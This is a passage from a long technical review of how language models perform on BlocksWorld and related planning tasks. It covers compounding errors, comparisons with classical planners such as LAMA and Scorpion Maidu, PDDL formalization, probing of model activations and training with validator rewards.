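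The calculation also shows that a score of zero on large problems doesn't necessarily mean that a model's ability has suddenly dropped. A model that gets each move right 90% of the time, on small and large problems alike, would complete a 59-move plan only 0.2% of the time, so 25 attempts would most likely all fail.

If the error rate per action is constant, doubling the length of a plan squares the success rate. A model that completes 80% of 20-action plans should complete 64% of 40-action plans. If it completes only 20% of the longer plans, its error rate per action must have risen, perhaps because there were more blocks to keep track of or because the larger problems required harder choices.

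DeepSeek-R1 did better on large problems than a constant error rate would predict. It scored 44.1% on the four-block problem, which takes seven moves, so it got each move right about 89% of the time. At that rate, its score should have fallen to 11% with 10 blocks and 1% with 20, but Apple places the collapse at 30. Perhaps R1 made fewer mistakes per move on the larger problems. It may also have had particular difficulty with the four-block problem, such as overlooking that the finished stack has to be in the first position.

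A constant error rate is hard to tell from a growing one over a short range of plan lengths. In December 2025, La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on BlocksWorld problems whose shortest plans had 2–4, 6–8 or 10–12 actions, and told it to find a plan of that length. They compared it with a system in which the same model described the problem in PDDL and a classical planner solved it. The two did equally well on the short and medium plans, and the planner-based system was 7 percentage points better on the longest.

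This could mean that GPT-5-mini begins to struggle at around ten actions, or that it has a constant error rate per action. If that rate were 0.66% and the planner-based system made no mistakes, the gap would be about 2 percentage points for 3 actions, 4.5 for 7 and 7 for 11. The two smaller gaps would be easy to miss in a modest number of problems. Even the longest of these plans are shorter than some in PlanBench, so the test shows little about long plans.

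The difference was larger on the Tower of Hanoi, where GPT-5-mini solved 73% of the problems alone and 91% with the planner. La Malfa and colleagues present this as evidence against Apple's conclusion. It does count against a permanent limit on what language models can do, but Apple tested older models, and its measurements could still be right for them.

### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

When accuracy falls on longer problems, the model may be choosing the wrong blocks, or it may know what to do but lose track of where the blocks are. To tell which, researchers have to remove one of the two tasks, either choosing blocks or tracking their positions.

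Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The larger models were almost always right on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of the sequences by turn 15. A model can therefore fail a long task even when it has a complete plan and all the knowledge it needs.

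Models became less accurate as they went through this task, partly because their earlier mistakes were still in the text they were reading. The researchers showed this by replacing the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text also mattered. Larger models were no less affected by their own mistakes, but reasoning models were largely unaffected.

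Stechly and colleagues had argued that compounding errors couldn't fully explain why accuracy falls on longer problems. They asked GPT-4-Turbo to simplify long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result was a whole number from 1 to 9. Only 118 different operations can occur in such an expression, and the model got each one right when tested on it separately. Its accuracy still fell on long expressions, so they concluded that it hadn't learned the procedure.

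But simplifying a long expression takes more than these 118 operations. The model also has to find the innermost brackets and copy everything else correctly, and it could make mistakes in either. Sinha and colleagues also show that a model can be much more accurate on an isolated step than on the same step late in a long task. Similarly, in BlocksWorld, a model may know that it can pick up only a clear block and still be wrong about which blocks are clear after 30 actions.

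Sinha and colleagues believe that the failures in Apple's experiment were mainly of this kind. They reason that the models must have known the correct plan because they followed it for many moves before going wrong. This argument is fairly convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives the next move, but less so for BlocksWorld, where a model can make many legal moves without getting closer to the goal. Apple's record of the first illegal move doesn't show whether the earlier moves were useful.

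For GPT-4, comparing prompts is more informative than the curve. The model solved 3.8% of the 261 problems without help and 59.3% of the same problems with an explanation of how to stack the blocks. Because the problems were the same, their length alone can't explain the low score without help. GPT-4 either lacked a suitable method or didn't use one, and even with the explanation it failed about two problems in five.

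Reasoning models have since become far more reliable at carrying out long sequences of steps. In the running-total task, when DeepSeek-V3 had to respond immediately, it couldn't complete four steps in a single answer, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100, over ten times the number of actions needed to build a tower of 100 blocks.

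## Frontier models against classical planners

A model that can carry out thousands of simple steps in a row should be able to write a BlocksWorld plan with hundreds of actions. Some classical planners also fail on problems of that size, so researchers can compare the two directly. By early 2026, the best models had caught up with leading general-purpose planners on large BlocksWorld problems. This is weaker evidence of search skill than it sounds, because a simple procedure finds a valid plan for a BlocksWorld problem of any size.

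### The competition test

Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp specialise in classical planning, and two of them helped write Scorpion Maidu, one of the planners they tested. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (revised May 2026), they generated 45 new instances for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, using the competition's size ranges. The BlocksWorld instances have between 5 and 477 blocks, and the longest plan that the planner LAMA found for one of them has 1,194 actions.

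Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt per instance, without tools. VAL checked the answers, and any valid plan counted. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per instance. LAMA is the usual baseline in studies of language models. DecStar won the competition's track for finding plans quickly, and Scorpion Maidu won the track for satisficing planning. The researchers also ran an obfuscated version that replaced the names with random strings, which makes no difference to the planners.

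| Solver | BlocksWorld (45) | BlocksWorld, obfuscated | All domains (360) | All domains, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA | 28 | 28 | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 | 161 | 142 |
| DecStar | 26 | 26 | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
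| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 solved 3 BlocksWorld instances, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 solved 21. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest total, but it trails the best planner in half of the domains:

| Domain | Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best classical planner |
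|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 38 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 44 | 31 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors in a lift | 36 | 45 |
| BlocksWorld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 34 | 29 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 30 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 25 | 21 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on another planet | 16 | 34 |
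| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked places | 15 | 22 |

Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well in domains with repetitive plans, such as Spanner and Childsnack. If the researchers had left out either of these two domains, Scorpion Maidu would have finished ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro overall.

Some of the models' valid plans were very long, including one of 1,729 actions that GPT-5 produced in Miconic. The largest BlocksWorld instance in the test had 477 blocks, and Corrêa and colleagues do not report that any model solved it. LAMA produced a BlocksWorld plan of 1,194 steps. In a later paper on optimal plans, Bohnet and colleagues overstate the models' results, describing the study as showing that models solved BlocksWorld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of 1,194 steps.

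### Recognising BlocksWorld in disguise

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solved many fewer BlocksWorld tasks when random strings replaced the names, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only three fewer. Gemini's drop may have been smaller because it identified the domain despite the new names. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it consistently identified BlocksWorld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of their rules, but never identified the other four domains.

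Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 31 on obfuscated BlocksWorld is therefore weak evidence that it could solve an equally large problem in an unfamiliar domain. The other domains provide better evidence. Obfuscation reduced the number of instances it solved from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. The loss was seven in each group, so the model didn't need to recognise a domain to keep most of its score. It did need more reasoning tokens for the obfuscated instances, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

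### How much 45 instances can settle

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five more BlocksWorld instances than Scorpion Maidu, a small lead in a sample of 45. If the instances are a random sample from the generator, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are 61% to 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50% to 77% for Scorpion Maidu, and 33% to 61% for GPT-5.

Every solver attempted the same instances, so comparing them instance by instance would be more precise than comparing these intervals, but the published totals don't show which instances each solver got right. The comparison would favour Gemini most if it solved all 29 of the instances Scorpion Maidu solved and five more. Even then, if two equally good solvers differed on five instances, all five differences would favour the same solver one time in sixteen.

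Gemini 3 Pro solved four more BlocksWorld instances with random names than with ordinary ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in Spanner. Random names are unlikely to make a problem easier, so differences of a few instances may be due to chance variation between attempts. The test clearly shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro is far better than GPT-4.1 at BlocksWorld, but not that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than Scorpion Maidu.

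### Shortest plans for thousands of blocks

Corrêa and colleagues accepted plans of any length. In April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined whether Gemini 3 Pro's plans were also as short as possible. They created four series of BlocksWorld instances:

- **High Towers** always has 12 towers and one goal block, but the towers grow from about 10 blocks to about 1,000.
- **Harvest** keeps the towers between 5 and 8 blocks high and increases their number from 4 to 207, with one goal block in each.
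- **Interleaved Harvest** is similar but has two goal blocks in each tower.
- **Grand Challenge** increases the height of the towers, their number and the number of goal blocks together.

Except in Interleaved Harvest, no two goal blocks start in the same tower, so a simple formula gives the length of the shortest plan. Let *T* be the set of goal blocks and depth(*b*) the number of blocks on top of goal block *b*. Each covering block has to go to the table, which takes two actions. The goal block at the bottom of the new tower stays where it is, and each of the others takes two actions to move. The total is

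*C* = Σ 2 · depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1), summed over the blocks *b* in *T*.

The smallest Grand Challenge instance has 50 blocks, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. The formula doesn't quite fit High Towers. With one goal block it gives only even numbers, but the plan lengths listed for that series are all odd, presumably because the hand also has to pick up the goal block at the end.

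A solver needs no search for these problems. It has to find the blocks above each goal block, remove them, and stack the goal blocks in order. The main difficulty is reading the initial state. The PDDL file lists the facts in a jumbled order, so the solver must find the fact that block 34 is on block 3, then the fact that block 26 is on block 34, and so on up the tower.

The researchers compared Gemini with LAMA and A\*/LM-Cut, a planner that guarantees shortest plans. For every series except Interleaved Harvest, they also tested Gemini on a version that describes the problem as a graph of points joined by arrows. A fixed root point represents the table, another point represents the hand, and each tower is a chain of arrows leading from the root. The solver detaches and reattaches the last point in a chain, under the same restrictions as in BlocksWorld.

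| Series | Instances | Gemini 3 Pro, valid plans | Of these, shortest possible | Gemini 3 Pro, graph version | LAMA, 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 7 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 2 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | Not tested | 10 |

Gemini solved some very large problems. In High Towers, it found a shortest plan of 619 actions for an instance with about 3,700 blocks. In the graph version of Grand Challenge, it found a shortest plan of 1,284 actions for an instance with more than 5,000 blocks, but it failed on the smallest instance, which needs only 22 actions.

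### Where the summary and the tables disagree

In their abstract, Bohnet and colleagues write that models track the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision". This is true of the plans Gemini completed in Grand Challenge and High Towers, which were all as short as possible. But the abstract describes only the successes. Across the four series, Gemini solved 61 of 174 instances (35%) and found a shortest plan for 43 (25%). The series were designed to continue until the model failed, so a low overall percentage does not by itself indicate poor performance.

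Some of the paper's more specific claims conflict with its own detailed results:

- The text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest series, but the counts are 14 of 43 and 18 of 50, or 33% and 36%.
- The researchers say that Gemini's successful Harvest plans were always optimal. Five of the 14 were longer than necessary, including one with 456 actions where 268 were enough.
- They say that LAMA's plans for Interleaved Harvest were consistently less efficient than Gemini's. With 8 and 10 towers, LAMA found a shortest plan and Gemini's plans were 31% and 25% longer.
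- They say that A\*/LM-Cut failed on every instance, but it solved the easiest one in High Towers.

Interleaved Harvest is the most informative series about how Gemini plans. The shortest solution moves the upper goal block in each tower straight to the new tower while uncovering the lower one. Gemini usually missed this shortcut, and most of its valid plans were between 20% and 35% longer than necessary. It reliably produced the shortest plans only when the obvious method was also the most efficient.

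The comparison is also lopsided because the planners had only 60 seconds per instance. Corrêa and colleagues gave LAMA 30 minutes, and it solved 28 of their 45 BlocksWorld instances. The "hard wall" that Bohnet and colleagues describe is the limit of what LAMA could solve in one minute. They report no time limit for Gemini, which may have needed more than a minute for its larger solutions. For example, a model that writes 100 tokens a second would take almost four minutes to produce the reasoning that Gemini typically used for a 500-action plan.

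That estimate comes from the paper's finding that when Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, whichever series the problem came from. The researchers take this as evidence that the model works through the problem one step at a time. A solver following a fixed procedure should need about the same effort for each action, whereas one that had to compare more and more alternatives would need more effort per action as the problems grew.

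The ratio doesn't show what the model does with those 47 tokens. It might update a record of the blocks after every action, or it might list the blocks to remove, write out the plan and check it once or twice. Either method would make the reasoning grow in proportion to the plan. The researchers could see only token counts and summaries of the reasoning, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model was repeating a pattern.

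The invalid plans suggest that Gemini often used the right method but made a mistake in carrying it out. In Grand Challenge, 5 of its 17 failures were plans of exactly the optimal length, and High Towers has at least ten more. A plan of that length is probably mostly right, with an error such as a wrong block name or two actions in the wrong order. Bohnet and colleagues describe a sudden switch from perfect optimality to complete failure, but VAL rejects a plan with one small error just as it rejects a hopeless one.

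### Beating a general planner

LAMA and Scorpion Maidu must work in any domain that PDDL can describe, so they have no built-in knowledge that the table always has room or that a tower built from the bottom up never needs rebuilding. They search for a plan using heuristics that must also work for lifts and planetary rovers. Large problems can also be hard because planners of this kind usually begin by listing every possible action for every combination of objects, and 600 blocks give about 720,000 ways to stack or unstack one block on another. This may help explain why LAMA failed in High Towers at about that size, even though the task was only to dig out one block.

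A program written for BlocksWorld can solve an instance by putting every block on the table and then building the goal. The fast programs of the 1990s would solve all 45 BlocksWorld instances in Corrêa and colleagues' test, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34. A short program that clears the goal blocks and then stacks them would find the shortest plan for most of Bohnet and colleagues' instances.

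Gemini seems to succeed by using the same methods. Corrêa and colleagues found that it often put all the blocks on the table and built the goal from scratch, without checking which parts of the towers it could keep. The comparison was therefore between a planner that searches without any knowledge specific to BlocksWorld and a model that uses a good method but has to carry it out without mistakes. The instances favour a solver with such knowledge because they follow the competition's Learning track, in which planners could be trained on smaller instances of a domain before the test. The three classical planners had no such preparation, while Gemini's training data almost certainly included text about BlocksWorld.

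The result still isn't trivial, because nobody told Gemini which method to use, and choosing a suitable one is part of planning. It also solved problems in seven other domains without special programming, so a general planner is the right comparison for someone who needs a tool for many domains. But a BlocksWorld test would have to require shortest plans on instances with overlapping deadlocks to show whether a model can search through difficult alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues didn't require shortest plans, and Bohnet and colleagues' main series contain no deadlocks.

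Sokoban requires more search, because the player can only push boxes and may be unable to undo a bad push. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the Sokoban instances, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini also missed nine Miconic instances that every planner solved, even though Miconic can be solved simply by having the lift fetch and deliver the passengers one at a time.

The planners also need much less computing power. They ran on a single processor core and often took only seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. DeepSeek-R1 still solved fewer BlocksWorld instances than any of the three planners.

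### Models from late 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to be the newest model in a published comparison with classical planners on BlocksWorld. The closest test of later models uses sliding puzzles, in which the player moves numbered tiles around a four-by-four board with one empty space. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (October 2026), Cheng and Ling asked seven models for complete solutions without tools or feedback. The main test had 320 boards, some with blocked squares, and their shortest solutions were 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves long. Each model tried every board three times.

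| Model | Reached the goal | Found a shortest solution | Average extra moves when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

The top three models of late 2026 also solved every board in a harder set that needed 50 or 60 moves, but their plans were usually longer than necessary, with an average of 71 to 99 extra moves. In Grand Challenge, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro either found a shortest plan or failed.

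In Grand Challenge, any sensible method leads to a short solution. On a sliding-puzzle board, many reasonable-looking moves lead to detours, and the solver has to look ahead to avoid them. Cheng and Ling chose boards that were fairly convenient for a search program, which could discard every move that did not bring a tile closer to its destination and still find a shortest solution.

Given these results, the same models would probably solve almost all small and medium-sized BlocksWorld problems. The results don't show how the models would perform on problems with hundreds of blocks, where the initial state alone fills several pages.

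The comparisons with planners also included only solvable instances, so they did not test whether a model notices that a goal is impossible. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested models on 50 tasks from five domains, including BlocksWorld. Ten of the tasks were impossible, and the models recognised these in fewer than 10% of attempts. But the models were older ones, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the result may not apply to Astra or Claude Fable 5.

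### Writing the problem for a planner

A model can also act as a formalizer, writing the problem in PDDL and leaving the search to a classical planner, as GPT-5-mini did in La Malfa and colleagues' test. *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) compared formalizers with models that plan directly on 200 BlocksWorld problems with 5 to 100 blocks.

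When the models had to write the plan themselves, all three solved 20% or fewer of the problems with 30 blocks. As a formalizer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every size. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller, non-reasoning model, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks but fell to 30% at 100 blocks. It returned to 100% when the researchers gave it the description one sentence at a time.

The formalizer's task in this test was close to copying. The researchers supplied the PDDL rules, so the model had to write only the list of blocks, the initial state and the goal. The description already stated each fact separately, so "Block 1 is on top of block 3" becomes a single line of PDDL, and the model never has to decide which block to move. Of Qwen's faulty files, 64% contained extra facts about the initial state and 57% left out part of the goal.

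Some of these scores may measure transcription alone, with no plan involved. In a later version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues explain that the planner often crashed on such large problems, so they counted a file as correct if its blocks, initial facts and goals all matched the reference.

The researchers then made the translation harder by shortening the descriptions. Instead of listing each block, a description might say that a stack contains *n* odd-numbered blocks in increasing order from top to bottom. A single sentence could now stand for dozens of lines of PDDL, and the formalizers did much worse. Gemini 3 Flash recovered its perfect score when the researchers asked it to write a Python program that generates the PDDL file.

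Gemini 3 Flash, which scored low on direct planning, is a smaller model than Gemini 3 Pro and received the problems in English. These differences may explain why Gemini 3 Pro did better, scoring 35 out of 45 on instances with up to 477 blocks. The title of Jiang and colleagues' paper makes a general claim about language models as planners. Their evidence supports that claim only for the models and prompts they used, and Corrêa and colleagues' results contradict it.

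Descriptions written by people are less orderly than either kind in that study. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (September 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals for video-game testing and other domains, though not BlocksWorld. Employees of their company, most with no experience of PDDL, wrote the goals. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available facts and objects, and the models were supposed to notice this. The models were right in 92% to 96% of cases. Their errors included writing a PDDL goal when none could capture the request.

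Mistakes like that are easy to miss because the planner solves whatever problem the file describes, and VAL confirms that the plan is valid for that file, even if the user wanted something else. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), which includes tests of GPT-5.5, therefore scores separately whether the planning tools accept a file and whether it matches the intended problem.

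High scores for systems that combine a language model with a planning method also need careful interpretation, because they don't show what the model could do alone. *EvoPlan* (July 2026) solved every instance of four BlocksWorld variants, including two with renamed actions, using the open model Gemma 4 31B. With Qwen3-32B, it solved 99.7% of the ordinary instances but only 74.0% of those with misleading names. The planning method was the same, so the choice of model affected the results.

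A reasoning model may also do the solver's work by solving the problem before it writes the file. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, November 2026) examined the reasoning of three open models on BlocksWorld and three other kinds of problem. Although the prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, they still tried out possible answers in their reasoning in 85% of cases, and often reached a complete solution.

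BlocksWorld in PDDL was the main exception. Models did some of the solving themselves in 51% of cases, but this took up only about 4% of their reasoning. The share was 16 percentage points higher when they had to write a Python program for the same problems. A Python program requires the model to design the search itself, while a planner handles the search in PDDL. The PDDL prompt also included a finished problem file as a reference, which may have made models less likely to work through the instance.

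## Training and probing experiments

A program that executes a BlocksWorld plan computes the complete state after every action, even if the model that wrote the plan didn't describe it. Some researchers compare these states with the model's internal activity to find out whether it keeps track of the blocks. Others use them to create training data or rewards, because the program can identify the first action that breaks a rule.

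### Reading the state from a model's activity

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact, such as "B is clear", from those numbers. To train one, researchers run the model on many partial plans and record the numbers. A simulator supplies the correct label for each plan, whereas people would have to label most other kinds of text by hand.

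The usual probe is linear. If *h* is the list of numbers and *w* is a list of weights of the same length, the probe estimates the probability that B is clear as

1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*h*)),

where *w*·*h* is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Training changes only the weights and leaves the language model as it was. If the probe is then right about plans it hasn't seen, the model's activity contains the fact in a form that is easy to read out. A more powerful classifier might deduce the fact from other information in the activity, so its success would be weaker evidence.

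In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) used probes to look for signs that language models plan ahead. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on plans of up to six actions. The models only had to fill in the missing block names, and the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps each time. With six blocks, the models filled in 61% and 63% of the six-action plans without a mistake.

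Probes read the positions of the blocks less accurately at later steps. The best probe predicted the answer to the sixth step from the activity at the first step 51% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random choice among six colours. This is some evidence of looking ahead, but the test used only about 80 plans. The prompt also contained the goal, and the last action of a shortest plan always puts a block where the goal requires it. A probe could therefore narrow down the sixth answer from the goal alone.

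Men and colleagues also stopped the models from attending to the block names in earlier steps, then restored attention to one step at a time. Restoring the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24. They took this as proof that the model plans beyond the next action. But the second step also helps determine where the blocks are now, which a model needs to represent even if it never plans ahead.

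### Knowing the rules and reaching the goal

In June 2026, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, asked whether a model that learns to produce good plans also learns a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state and of what each action does. They fine-tuned gemma2-9b-instruct, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on BlocksWorld problems with 3 to 5 blocks and on a version of Logistics without trucks. For each domain they made three training sets of equal size:

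- plans by the classical planner Fast Downward;
- random walks, which are short series of randomly chosen legal actions, with the final state serving as the goal;
- random walks that never return to an earlier state.

After training, the models solved nearly all of 166 new BlocksWorld problems of the same size. The researchers then cut off each valid plan at a random point and added every possible next action in turn, legal or not. With *n* blocks there are 2*n*² possible actions, of which at most *n* are legal. With five blocks, at most 5 of the 50 actions are legal, so a probe that classified every action as illegal would be right at least 90% of the time.

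To avoid rewarding such a probe, the researchers used the F1 score. It combines precision *P*, the share of actions the probe calls legal that really are legal, with recall *R*, the share of legal actions that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that never finds a legal action scores 0.

Probes for legal actions scored close to 1 in the middle and upper layers, whichever training set the model had learned from. Probes for individual facts did less well, identifying perfectly whether the hand was empty but doing poorly at identifying which block was on which. Any particular pair of blocks is rarely stacked, so the probes had few positive examples to learn from, which may explain part of the difference. Emami and colleagues conclude that the models had recovered the world model only partially. They report probe scores only for fine-tuned models, so it is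 unclear how much of this information the original model already had.

They also checked whether the model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. The best planners did worst on this test:

| Training plans | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | All legal actions ranked above illegal ones | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
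| Random walks without returns | 99% | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| Fast Downward's plans | 100% | 9% | 59% | 6% |

The low rankings are weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the rules. Training on good plans teaches a model to predict one good action, but doesn't make a legal but pointless action more probable than an illegal one. The walks without returns have a similar effect. Putting B back on the table right after picking it up from there is legal, but it recreates an earlier state, so it never occurs in those walks. A model that learned this pattern would fail the ranking test even if it represented the rules perfectly. The probes could separate legal from illegal actions in all three cases.

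On problems with more blocks, the models trained on ordinary random walks reached no goals, although between 51% and 72% of their plans contained only legal actions. Their training walks had at most five actions, so the larger problems differed more from their training data than from that of the models trained on a planner's solutions. Probes for legal actions still scored well on these problems, so a model can have an excellent probe score even when it solves no problems.

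Emami and colleagues also trained versions that wrote out the state after every action. This did not significantly change how well probes could identify legal actions, and it sometimes made planning worse. With ordinary random walks, the share of goals reached fell from 97% to 75%, and 15% of plans contained a wrong state. Extra training data removed most of the drop, so the longer text probably just took more training to learn.

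### Testing whether the model uses the information

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use to choose its actions. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for a causal link. Researchers could test for one by changing the numbers that encode "B is clear" and seeing whether the model stops trying to pick up B.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a simpler task, in which a model reads a series of moves and writes the resulting state after each one. The researchers alter the state represented inside the model and check whether the model applies the next moves correctly to the altered state. The same method would suit BlocksWorld, since a simulator can compute the correct result of a move from any legal state.

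Such tests can fail even when a probe works well. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicted how strongly an agent favoured one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But when the researchers pushed the agent's internal activity towards a chosen action, the agent took that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than when they pushed in a random direction. They tried only certain layers and directions, so the information the probe detected may still have affected the agent's choices in some other way.

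### Rewards from a validator

Fine-tuning on a planner's solutions teaches a model to copy one plan per problem, even though many others may be valid. With a validator, researchers can reward any valid plan the model finds. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) describes a training system that accepts any plan the validator VAL accepts and needs a reference answer only when the task asks for an optimal plan. Planning problems can also supply rewards for individual steps, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) presents a dataset for this purpose.

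*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on ten domains including BlocksWorld. A valid plan earned a reward of 1, a plan that followed the rules but missed the goal earned 0.1, an unreadable answer earned 0, and a plan with an illegal action earned −0.1. An unreadable answer therefore scored higher than a readable plan with one illegal action. The method depends on a model that can already write well-formed plans, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on a planner's solutions.

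The BlocksWorld results varied widely with the details of training. A model trained to copy reference plans scored 96% after one pass through the training data, 50% after two passes and 90% after three. When the researchers removed the time stamps, brackets and end marker from the plans, the score after three passes was 4%. The model trained with rewards used the same shortened format and scored 92%.

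The rewards may have helped less than this large gain suggests, because the reward training began from a model that had made only one pass through the shortened plans. Scores can change so much between passes that this model may already have scored far above 4%. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the variation may also be due to chance.

### Learning from failed attempts

Reference plans contain no mistakes, so a model that learns only from these plans gets no practice in recovering from them. *Search, Fail, Recover* lets the model make mistakes during training and turns them into examples. The model, Qwen3-4B, writes one step at a time. At each step it can continue, declare the problem solved, or go back to an earlier numbered step and give a reason.

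Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to copy solutions by the planner FF.
2. It tries several continuations from partial solutions, and VAL checks them. The first attempts start near the end of a solution, and later ones start further back.
3. The model trains on the results. Successful branches become examples of how to continue. For a failed branch, the target answer is to return to the point where it left the correct path.

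During testing, the model has to decide for itself when to go back. The program then removes the abandoned steps from the model's context. The framework can also add a short note about what went wrong, which helped in the paper's Sudoku tests.

The paper's 9,132 BlocksWorld tasks have 3 to 12 blocks. The researchers used 3,035 of them for training, all with solutions of up to 16 actions. The 2,740 test tasks included solutions of up to 42 actions, so the test measured whether the model could solve problems that needed longer plans than any in its training set.

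| Model | Solved | Average returns to an earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 113.85 |
| Trained on correct solutions only | 29.37% | 0.03 |
| Trained on failed attempts too | 50.35% | 4.54 |

The model that learned from failures scored 21 percentage points higher than the one trained on correct solutions, though the paper's abstract gives the gain as 13. Both models did worse as solutions got longer, but the one that learned from failures stayed ahead throughout.

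Most of the gain from training on failures came on tasks the model solved without returning to an earlier step. The model solved about 690 test tasks (25.2%) that the other trained model did not, and only slightly more than 11% of those successes involved a return. The additional training must therefore have improved its ordinary choice of actions. Returns mattered more on long problems, occurring in about half of the successes at 28 actions, but the model solved few problems of that length.

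This experiment is also a limited test of recovery because no legal action in BlocksWorld leads to a dead end. A model needs to erase a step only if the step was illegal or would make the plan too long. The paper includes a better test, in which the model moves through a graph and can see only the exits from its current position. A legal move can then lead to a dead end that becomes visible several moves later. Training on failures raised the success rate in this task from 3.8% to 76.5%.

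The exploration produced many additional training examples, which could by themselves explain part of the improvement in BlocksWorld. For comparison, *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, another small model, on 10,200 plans with 8 or 9 blocks. The paper then added examples in which a correct partial plan ends in an illegal move, followed by a special token meaning "abort". The model learned to abandon a plan once it had made a mistake.

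With this training, the model completed an answer for 93.1% of the test problems, and 94.1% of those answers were correct. A second model, trained only on correct plans, got 75.1% right when its least confident answers were discarded so that it answered the same share of problems. But the first model's extra examples had also given it nine times as many training updates. With the same number of updates, the second model reached 88.4%. About 13 points of the 19-point gap therefore came from longer training, and about 6 from learning when to abort.

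### Training on every intermediate step

*Planning with Transformers* describes a model with only about 25 million parameters, which the researchers trained from scratch to follow a fixed procedure of taking the towers apart and then building the goal. A surrounding program gives the model the current towers, the goal and the current phase (unstacking or stacking). The model writes the next block to move, the resulting arrangement and a pointer to the next instruction. For a tower with B1 at the bottom, B6 in the middle and B2 on top, it writes that B2 moves and that B1 and B6 remain. The program then starts the next step with only the new arrangement and the goal, so the model never has to read its earlier output.

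The researchers trained the model on 500 problems of each size from 5 to 40 blocks and tested it on 50 new ones of each size. It solved all 1,800 test problems when the blocks started in a single tower, and all but two of 1,800 when they could start in several towers. It also solved the eight-block version from all 40,320 possible orders of a single starting tower.

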